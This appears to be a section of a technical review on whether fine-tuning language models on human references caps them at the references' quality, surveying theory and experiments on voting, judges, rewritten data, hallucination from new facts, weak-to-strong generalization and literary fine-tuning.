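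Some developers have stopped using references for evaluation. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 report from the AI company Cohere, describes having GPT-5.6 Sol score accuracy and fluency separately, without a reference, and averaging the two scores. To justify this, the report cites Lavie and colleagues as having shown that strong language models agree well with people, while metrics such as XCOMET and MetricX no longer do. That is a fair summary of the study's results for ranking translation systems, but on single passages MetricX-25 outperformed GPT-4.1 even without a reference. GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than GPT-4.1, though, and may have closed the gap.

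## Theory: what imitating a reference can and cannot achieve

A model that copies its references perfectly is, on average, exactly as good as they are. This is the basis for the claim that fine-tuning on human references caps a model at their quality. The proof is correct, but real training rarely meets its assumptions. A model can therefore exceed its references, and it can also make a common human mistake more often than people do.

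### Where the cap comes from

Different people would answer the same prompt differently, so one can treat a reference as a random draw. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an annotator answers prompt $x$ with $y$. With unlimited references, the average SFT loss for that prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the references. It measures how much annotators vary, and training can't change it. The second term is the divergence between the annotators' distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same result. A model that minimizes the loss therefore reproduces the annotators' distribution exactly, so its outputs have the same average quality as theirs.

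If 70% of translators translate the earlier French sentence, *Il pleut*, as "It is raining" and 30% translate it as "It is snowing", a model with the same 70–30 split has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives the correct translation 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39. The more accurate model has the higher loss, so SFT would train it to write "It is snowing" more often.

The cap applies to the average, not to each output. If 70% of references are good and an exact copy's outputs are independent of them, the copy beats the reference on 21% of prompts and loses to it on another 21%. Some outputs being better than their references is therefore no evidence that a model has passed the cap.

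A model that copies its references exactly can sometimes outscore everyone who wrote them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that an exact copy of several experts can't outscore the best of them if each expert answers a random, equal share of the prompts. This can change if the experts choose their prompts. When a lawyer answers the legal questions and a doctor the medical ones, a copy of both can outscore either of them on the whole set, because neither could have answered the other's half so well. The copy's score still only equals the average score of the references.

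The derivation assumes unlimited references, a model that fits them exactly, and outputs sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. In practice, developers have a limited number of references, often one per prompt, and don't train to a perfect fit, so the model still relies partly on what it learned in pretraining. Developers also often favour likely outputs when sampling, which can remove errors that only a few annotators make.

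### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely outputs, has a similar effect. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. A lower temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If we apply this to the two whole translations of *Il pleut*, the probability of the correct one rises from 70% to 84% at temperature 0.5, and to over 99.9% at 0.1. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, which leaves only the top choice. The model's probabilities reflect how often annotators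 gave each answer, so sharpening them acts like a vote among the annotators.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on the written moves and results of games from the website Lichess, without the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Three models' training games came from players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. The 1000 model was nearer 1450, which would still give it an expected score of about 93% against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither exceeded its limit.

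The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to analyse 100 games by the model with the lowest limit. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly find reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in a different way, because a vote among them removes blunders that few of them share.

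The model with the 1500 limit did not outplay the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger players make less varied mistakes, and they found that moves in common positions became less varied as the limit rose. One failure among three models is weak evidence for that explanation. They also warn that removing errors is different from finding moves that no human expert could have devised.

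A model can give the right answer even when most of the experts it imitates are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on text generated from the experts' beliefs. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but only about 20% at temperature 1. About 20 experts agree on the right answer to each question and the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common.

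In ordinary prose, correct answers vary just as errors do. Suppose that 20% of translators write "It is raining", 20% "Rain is falling", 20% "It's raining" and 40% "It is snowing". Most of them are right, but the most common sentence is wrong, and a model sharpened to favor its most likely output would choose it. Averaging works best where a correct answer has only one form, such as a chess move or a number.

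Averaging requires more than one opinion. When each prompt has only one reference, the model can only average across similar prompts, by learning how annotators usually treat sentences of that kind. Results from chess models suggest that this is possible, because most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the training data. Such averaging may help explain why Pegasus and CodeT5 scored above the flawed summaries and code comments they learned to imitate.

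### When annotators share a mistake

Sharpening makes a model worse when most annotators make the same error. Suppose 60% of them translate *halb acht* as "half past eight" instead of "half past seven". A model that copies them exactly makes the mistake 60% of the time, while a sharpened model makes it every time, even though training worked as intended.

Hiring more annotators helps less than one might expect if their errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how many independent voters would produce a vote share as stable as that of $n$ correlated ones:

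$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two voters. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. This alone doesn't make a large vote wrong. If most voters are right on every question, a large enough vote still finds the answer, only more slowly. The errors that no number of extra voters can remove are on questions that most of them get wrong.

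Replacing the annotators with several models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Training a model on its own majority answer can make an error permanent. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods that reward a model for agreeing with its most common answer. If that answer starts with a probability of at least 75%, and each round uses 32 samples, it has at least a 98% chance of surviving ten rounds, whether or not it is right. The result applies to adapting a model to one question in isolation. Training on many questions together can overcome the problem, because what the model learns from one may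 correct its answer to another.

A shared misconception stops being the majority answer if specialists write enough of the references. Suppose specialists are right 95% of the time and everyone else only 20%, because they share a misconception. If specialists write 10% of the references, 27.5% are right and a sharpened model learns the error. If they write 60%, 65% are right and it learns the correct answer. In simulations where experts wrote mostly about what they knew, Abreu and colleagues' model learned nearly all the facts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of them.

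People who write on the web choose their subjects, so pretraining text may benefit from this effect. Paid annotators, however, often answer whatever prompt comes next. A developer who assigns prompts at random therefore gives up one way for a model to outperform the people it imitates, but could recover it by matching prompts to annotators' expertise.

Some questions require knowledge that no single expert has. One expert might know where a person works, and another where that employer has its headquarters. Abreu and colleagues tested a larger model on questions that combined two experts' facts. It answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule answered 20% correctly. Imitation can therefore go beyond voting, though less reliably.

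### What pretraining contributes

The derivation of the cap doesn't account for what the model knew before SFT, even though pretraining has already taught it from far more text than its annotators could write. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

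*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) measures how little information such an adaptation needs. It looks for the shortest computer program that brings a pretrained model up to a given score, counting any prompt, training examples or new weights in the program. A program of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the English–French translation score of the model Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. That is far too little information to teach a model French, so the ability must have come from pretraining. Some of the gain may come from getting the model to give a translation and then stop, which would also fit the hypothesis.

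The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that more fine-tuning data keeps helping. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on tasks such as reasoning kept rising with the number of examples, and that models could use knowledge acquired after pretraining. It calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes can bring a large improvement, but one small model reached its best score in maths only with about 6 gigabytes. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that a small SFT set mainly selects existing abilities while a large one can also change them.

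If SFT mainly selects an ability the model already has, a weak reference may do this almost as well as a strong one. A clumsy translation still shows the model that it should translate, and the model may then translate better than the annotator did. But the same few examples also select habits. The model can learn little from an annotator's random slips, but it can pick up the length, tone and tendency to add facts that recur across examples. In the 2023 news study, five XSum references in the prompt made a model's summaries much less faithful. Five examples are very unlikely to have removed its ability to summarize faithfully, but they were enough to show it a different way of writing.

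By this reasoning, a large set of weak references could do more damage than a small one, because more data and longer training bring the model closer to the perfect fit that the cap depends on. Measuring how much of its own ability a model keeps in practice takes experiments, such as weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong model on a weaker one's answers.

### What a judge adds

Choosing between references and model outputs beats using either alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose that references are good 70% of the time and model outputs 80%, with independent errors. Both are good for 56% of prompts and both are bad for 6%. The judge's choice matters only for the remaining 38%. If it picks the good text from a mixed pair with accuracy $a$, the share of good texts in the chosen set is

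$$0.56 + 0.38a.$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time produces a set that is 82.6% good, which is better than either source but only slightly above the 80% from taking every model output. If the judge's accuracy is below about 63%, taking every model output is better, because the model's output is the good one in 24 of every 38 mixed pairs, so always choosing it is right 63% of the time.

The threshold rises as the model improves. The table keeps the references at 70% and compares two models:

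| Judge's accuracy on mixed pairs | Chosen set, if 80% of model outputs are good | Chosen set, if 95% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 82.6% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 98.5% |

With the better model, comparing outputs with references is worthwhile only if the judge is more than about 89% accurate. At the same accuracy, a judge that once improved the data would now make it worse than the model's outputs alone.

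People and models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, and these correlated errors reduce the benefit further. Suppose the 80% model and the references are both bad for 15% of prompts instead of 6%. Only 20% of pairs are mixed, and a judge with 70% accuracy produces a set that is 79% good, slightly worse than the model's outputs. Even a perfect judge could reach only 85%.

A judge can also filter one model's outputs without comparing them with references. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a simplified case in which a model labels examples as one of two classes and a judge decides which labels to keep. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the judge keeps a correct label and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels learns the task perfectly if the original error rate is below

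$$\frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi},$$

and learns the exact opposite if the rate is above it. This is majority voting again, because the threshold marks the point at which half of the kept labels are correct. Suppose that 60% of labels are wrong, and the judge keeps 90% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The threshold is 67%, and 57% of the kept labels are correct, so training succeeds. Without the judge, it would fail.

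Selection is harder on real tasks, where it is difficult to predict which model will judge well. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then tried three ways of selecting some for training. A version of Llama-3 that wrote better summaries, measured by word overlap with human ones, selected no better than chance. Llama-2's own selection worked better, and choosing the summaries closest to the human references worked best. An eighth of the model-written summaries, chosen this last way, trained a better summarizer than all the human ones did. But this selection required the human references, and the summarizer was also scored by word overlap with human summaries, so the experiment does not show that the references were unnecessary.

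In preference training, training a reward model first and then using it to score new outputs often works better than training directly on the same preference pairs, even though the extra step adds no human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods should give the same result under ideal conditions. The paper also compares them on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same preference data and starting point for both. In the two-step version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and was trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's summaries above those from direct training.

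Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging summaries is easier to learn than writing them, because a reward model only has to capture what makes a summary good, while the writer has to produce one. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the writer. They present this as the explanation with the least evidence against it, not as proven. It would explain why limited human supervision can improve a model more as judgments than as demonstrations, at least until training begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

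### When checking is easier than writing

All of these gains depend on a judge that can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability with the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's outputs after a judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus their average quality before. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a judge keeps 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The kept answers are then 60% right, and the gap is 10 percentage points. When the model judges its own outputs, the gap estimates how much it could gain by training on those it keeps.

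Computer science gives a reason to expect models to be better at checking answers than at producing them. Solving a large Sudoku can require an enormous search, while checking a finished grid takes only a pass over its rows, columns and boxes. But an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. When Song and colleagues tested models on small four-by-four puzzles, most gained nothing from checking their own answers. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, benefited, with filtering raising its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

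*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later found a similar threshold. In its experiments, small models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when revising them with their own feedback. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what they could achieve with a perfect judge. The threshold may depend on the task and the model family, since other studies have found gains in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

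Song and colleagues paired different writers and judges. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger writer narrowed it because a better model's remaining errors are harder to spot. Both results match the arithmetic for mixed pairs.

Filtering can't create knowledge that neither the model nor the judge has. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe self-improvement without outside feedback as making it easier for a model to produce answers it already holds. They prove that the number of samples needed grows as the probability of the model's most likely answer falls. If that probability is 2%, for instance, 50 samples have a 64% chance of including the answer. Even then, the method helps only if the model's most likely answer is a good one.

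The limit is clearest on trivia, where Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one percentage point for models of every size, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Checking an answer about who won an election requires the same knowledge as giving one. If the model has never learned the fact, a reference written by someone who knows it supplies information that sampling and self-checking cannot.

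## Experiments that replace or repair the fine-tuning references

Dropping, rewriting or replacing weak references usually gives a better model than training on the originals, partly because the resulting data is of higher quality. Models also learn more easily from answers worded as a language model would word them, and even a correct reference can harm the model if it contains a fact the model doesn't know. Where people write better than the model, as in literary fiction, fine-tuning on their work still improves it.

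### Dropping and down-weighting references

The smallest repair leaves the references unchanged but trains less on the bad ones. To find these, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) used the model's own loss in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. They worked with Gigaword, which pairs news headlines with text from the articles. In a sample of 300 headlines, 35% contained a fact missing from the text. For example, one headline gave Thursday as the day of a Microsoft release, but the text named no day. A model has no way to predict such a fact, so these headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

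Loss truncation starts with ordinary SFT on all the headlines. Once the losses become informative, it skips the fraction $c$ of examples with the highest loss. Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6, so they must also have skipped many headlines that the text fully supported.

They prove a limit on how easily anyone could tell the model's outputs from human ones. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable), and let $p_c$ be the distribution of the references that remain. Then

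$$d^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, D(p_c \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + 2c + c^2.$$

With $c = 0.6$, the setting they used, the last two terms come to 1.56. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, the limit guarantees nothing, and the support for the method comes from its results.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The truncated model's headlines scored 3.79, the journalists' 3.63, and those of an ordinary model with beam search, a way of finding high-probability outputs, 3.51. The truncated model also needed a selection step that kept only its most probable headlines, which made them much less varied. The question also favours the model, because adding a correct detail that isn't in the article, such as "Thursday", lowers a journalist's score.

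A high loss shows only that a reference is unusual. If most references translated *Il pleut* as "It is snowing", loss truncation would tend to drop the correct ones.

Other models can supply a second opinion. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare the model in training with three models that developers have already fine-tuned. Let $r_\theta$ be the average log-probability per token that the model in training gives to a reference, and $\bar r$ the mean of the same figure for the other three. The loss is

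$$-\log \sigma(r_\theta - \bar r).$$

This has the same form as the loss for a reward model, but it compares models on one reference instead of comparing two outputs for one prompt. It pushes the model to give each reference a higher probability than the other models do. In practice, it multiplies the ordinary SFT update by a weight:

$$\tau = \frac{e^{\bar r}}{e^{\bar r} + e^{r_\theta}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the tokens of a reference a typical probability of 0.3. The reference's weight is 0.67 if the other models give those tokens 0.6, but only 0.25 if they give them 0.1, so a reference to which the other models give a low probability counts for much less.

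Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 240,000 examples from the OpenHermes collection. Its average score on six benchmarks was 61.94 with plain SFT and 63.52 with the new loss. The gain was under half a point on two other collections. A simpler repair, dropping the worst 20% of OpenHermes with an existing filter and then using plain SFT, scored 64.71. Combining the filter with the new loss gave 64.95.

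Most of this training data came from models, so it is only indirect evidence about human references. The closest test used Dolly, a set of answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Over ten passes through the data, the model trained with plain SFT got steadily worse, while the model trained with the new loss improved after an initial drop.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also supports fixing the data over changing the algorithm. In its experiments, plain SFT was competitive with reinforcement learning on the benchmarks tested once the training set had varied prompts and worked reasoning.

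### Rewriting human programs

Dropping a bad reference also discards whatever its writer got right. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the human solutions and changed only their presentation. The programs came from APPS and CodeContests, another collection of contest problems. Contestants write in a hurry, so they use variable names like "a" and "d" and put everything in one block.

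GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each program in three steps. It gave the variables descriptive names, split the code into small functions, and added a plan in plain English at the top. After the rewriting, Jain and colleagues ran the problem's tests and rejected any version that failed. They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B separately on the original programs and on the output of each step:

| Training programs | APPS introductory, 1 attempt | APPS interview, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 25 attempts |
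|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.7% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Variables renamed | 19.2% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Also split into functions | 22.7% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Plan also added | 22.1% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's own solutions | 21.1% | 4.1% | – |

Splitting the code into functions helped most. Training on just 15% of these restructured programs worked about as well as training on all the originals. The comparison is well controlled because each rewritten program should solve the same problem in the same way as the original. But the check for this was weak on APPS, because the typical introductory or interview problem in the training set had only one test. CodeContests had about 200 tests per problem, and the gain also appeared there.

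GPT-3.5 Turbo successfully restructured 94% of the CodeContests programs, even though it found a correct solution for only about half of the training problems when asked to solve them itself. It kept the programmer's idea and rewrote the presentation, whereas Yang and colleagues discarded the programmer's wording altogether when they rebuilt comments.

The model fine-tuned with plans solved 15.4% of 109 CodeContests problems within 100 attempts when it had to write its own plan, and 28.1% when it was given a plan taken from a correct human solution. Training on better-presented references had taught it to write code from a plan but hardly improved its ability to think of one.

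### Replacing human translations

A developer can also discard the human text and keep only the prompt. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues tried this in *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) with small English-to-German and English-to-Japanese translation models. For each English sentence, they had a model write 256 translations and trained on the one that a reference-free metric scored highest.

They scored the results with Comet20, a different metric from the one that picked the translations:

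| Fine-tuning data | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.79 | 47.04 |
| Model's own translations, without selection | 57.08 | 47.04 |
| Model's own best-scored translations | 59.63 | 51.39 |
| Human references | 60.95 | 50.96 |
| Own best-scored translations of 200,000 web sentences | 60.49 | 53.73 |
| PaLM 2's best-scored translations of 200,000 web sentences | 62.34 | 60.63 |

The rows for the model's own translations and the human references use the same English sentences, about 30,000 for German and 1,000 for Japanese, so they can be compared directly. Human references were clearly better for German and slightly worse for Japanese. The model gained nothing from training on its own translations without selection, so the improvement came from selecting translations with the metric.

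The model's main advantage was quantity, since the 200,000 web sentences needed no human translation. Training on them raised the Japanese score well above what 1,000 human references had achieved. For German, which had 30 times as many human references, the score remained slightly below what those references had achieved.

PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, produced the best training data. However, Finkelstein and colleagues had first fine-tuned PaLM 2 on the human references, so the small model still learned from them indirectly. Training the small model on the references before using PaLM 2's translations made almost no difference to its scores (62.35 for German and 60.58 for Japanese), perhaps because PaLM 2's translations already reflected what a model could learn from the references.

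Nine professional translators then marked errors in the German output. The model fine-tuned on references averaged 1.18 penalty points per segment. Further training on its own best-scored translations reduced this to 1.10, and further training on PaLM 2's reduced it to 1.09. Every fine-tuned model they rated was fine-tuned on references first, so their ratings support adding selected model outputs to human references, but only the Comet20 scores support replacing the references.

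Replacement answers can also be worse than the originals. Fan and colleagues had other models rewrite the OpenHermes answers. Plain SFT scored 61.94 with the original answers, 63.16 with those rewritten by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 60.18 with those rewritten by Yi-6B-Chat.

### Why familiar answers are easier to learn

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human and model-written answers to the same questions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on at most 1,000 examples per task and measured its accuracy on new questions:

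| Task | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| Short Python tasks (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

Llama-2-13B also did better with model-written answers in nine of ten comparisons, though usually by a smaller margin. In earlier experiments with ReST-EM, a self-improvement method from Google, training on a model's own correct solutions had a similar advantage over training on human ones.

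Training on the human answers also damaged abilities outside the task. Mistral solved 41.3% of the school maths questions before any of this training, 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems.

Asking GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step algebra solutions made them less useful for training, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. Greater detail therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of GPT-4's answers over human maths solutions, which are often terse. Ren and colleagues propose that familiarity also matters, and they measure it by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Before training, both models had lower perplexity on answers from any language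 model than on human ones.

To separate the effect of familiarity from that of content, researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and compared fine-tuning on low-perplexity and high-perplexity versions. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% with the familiar wording (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% with the unfamiliar wording (4.66). On school maths, the scores were 60.0% and 54.7% respectively. On common-sense questions, the difference was only two points.

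Familiarity can't explain the whole advantage, because Mistral still scored 11 points higher on school maths after fine-tuning on GPT-4's unfamiliar paraphrases than after fine-tuning on human answers. Some paraphrases may have been harder to follow as well as less familiar, in which case the experiment overstates the effect of familiarity.

Ren and colleagues also ran a test without a stronger model. They had Mistral rewrite the human school maths solutions in its own style and kept the 74% that still had the right final answer. Training Mistral on these raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 51.0%. Selecting easier problems can't entirely explain the gain, because a similar test on algebra used the same 240 or so problems for both the human and the rewritten solutions, and the rewritten ones still did slightly better (19.6% against 17.4%).

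On the common-sense questions, training on human explanations gave 68.0%, while training on answers that Mistral had written unaided gave 58.6%. A filter had removed every Mistral answer with the wrong final choice, but it couldn't detect bad reasoning that led to the right choice, and many of the remaining answers had this flaw.

The best compromise may be to correct the model's own answers. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 correct only the mistakes in Mistral's answers. After training on the corrected answers, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra and 40.9% on HumanEval, both higher than after training on GPT-4's own answers, and 56.2% on school maths, which was slightly lower.

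*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests why familiar text does less damage. It attributes the loss of old abilities to drift away from the text a model learned in pretraining. Mixing in text that the model had generated itself greatly reduced the loss. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in current models.

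The models Ren and colleagues trained date from 2023, and the gaps in the table may differ for newer ones. Still, researchers now often take the requests from people and the answers from models. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes taking requests from a million real chatbot conversations and having Llama-3.1-405B or Gemma-2-27B answer them. For agents that carry out research, the survey *Deep Research* (2025) reports that expert demonstrations are too expensive to collect at scale, so developers train on successful attempts by a stronger model or by the model itself.

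*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) argues that a model-written answer mixes the teacher model's pretrained knowledge with how it follows instructions. Suppressing that knowledge while the teacher wrote the answers made them more effective for training other models.

### Correct references that cause errors

Learning new facts from references can make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They treated all the reference answers as correct, so the experiment concerns what the model knew rather than annotators' mistakes.

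They first established which facts the model knew by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts with both greedy decoding and random sampling. They classed a fact as "unknown" if no answer was correct, "weakly known" if only random sampling produced a correct answer, "maybe known" if greedy decoding was right with only some prompts, and "highly known" if it was right with every prompt.

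They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets from each class. They measured accuracy on separate test questions, both at the point where it peaked on a development set (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes:

| Facts in the references | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: 50 passes | Highly known facts: stopped early | Highly known facts: 50 passes |
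|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. Learning one kind of unfamiliar fact, such as where places are, could also make the model worse at answering other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

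Most of this harm is avoidable. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early left most of the unknown facts unlearned. In mixed datasets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference if training stopped early, but prevented a large drop in accuracy if it continued. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also prevented this drop. The model then answered fewer than 60% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those was 61.8% whether training stopped early or continued.

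Training on facts that the model knew only some of the time gave the best accuracy, apparently because it made the model more reliable on other facts of the same kind. The safest references were less useful.

The result complicates the case for expert annotators, because SFT teaches a model their facts slowly and may make it forget others. It is less clear how far this applies to long answers, because the experiment used one model and answers of a few words. Later work points to a possible mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model that learns a new answer becomes more likely to produce the same name in unrelated contexts.

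### How much a strong model recovers from weak labels

If human references become worse than what a model could produce, the model needs to learn the task from them without learning their errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

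Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied the weak labels exactly would have a PGR of 0.

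When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 0.5. This is clear evidence that SFT doesn't always cap a model at the quality of its supervision, but correct labels would have recovered the other half of the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised the PGR to nearly 0.8. This term reduces the student's incentive to follow a label that contradicts its own strong prediction.

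Burns and colleagues got poor results when they trained a reward model for ChatGPT, and they conclude that preference training may work badly once models surpass their supervisors. None of their remedies worked in every setting.

Using a small model in place of a person may also make the results too optimistic. Pretraining text contains a lot of human writing, so a strong model may imitate a human annotator's errors more easily than a small model's errors. The language tasks also had yes-or-no answers, so the strong model had no style to copy.

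*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the student should not train too long on weak labels. The same advice follows from Gekhman and colleagues' results. Ye and colleagues instead propose iterative label refinement, which improves the labels between rounds of SFT.

### When human writing is the better reference

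Skilled people still wrote better literary prose than the models researchers tested, and training on human work helped most in this area. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. For $75 apiece, they wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

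The fine-tuned condition used only GPT-4o and 30 living authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the descriptions, leaving out the passages that the writing tasks were based on.

The 28 writers judged pairs of passages without knowing which was human, and never judged their own. So did 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage, with the figures for prompted models worked out from the published odds ratios:

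| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Expert readers clearly disliked the prompted models' writing, but after fine-tuning they preferred the models' writing modestly on quality and strongly on style. Fine-tuning also removed habits that the experts had disliked. Clichés accounted for part of their aversion to text that an AI detector could recognise before fine-tuning, but not after. The detector flagged 97% of passages from the prompted models and 3% from the fine-tuned ones.

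The two conditions differ in more than fine-tuning, because the prompted results include two other models and 20 more authors. Comparing only the 30 authors in both conditions removes the difference in authors. For 24 of them, readers chose the model's passage as better written more often after fine-tuning. The median gain across all 30 was 13 percentage points. The fine-tuned models also produced only one passage per author, so an unusually good or bad passage could sway that author's result.

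Readers compared the model's writing with that of talented human imitators, not with that of Han Kang or Rushdie, whose books were its references. Some of the best novelists alive wrote those references, so the model could have beaten the imitators even if it cannot write better than its references.

Models fine-tuned on authors with more text did not produce better results. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, before any editing. The references were cheap because the books already existed. At the rates of the writers in the study, 100,000 words of new prose would cost about $25,000. Many authors are also suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

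## Experiments with preference training

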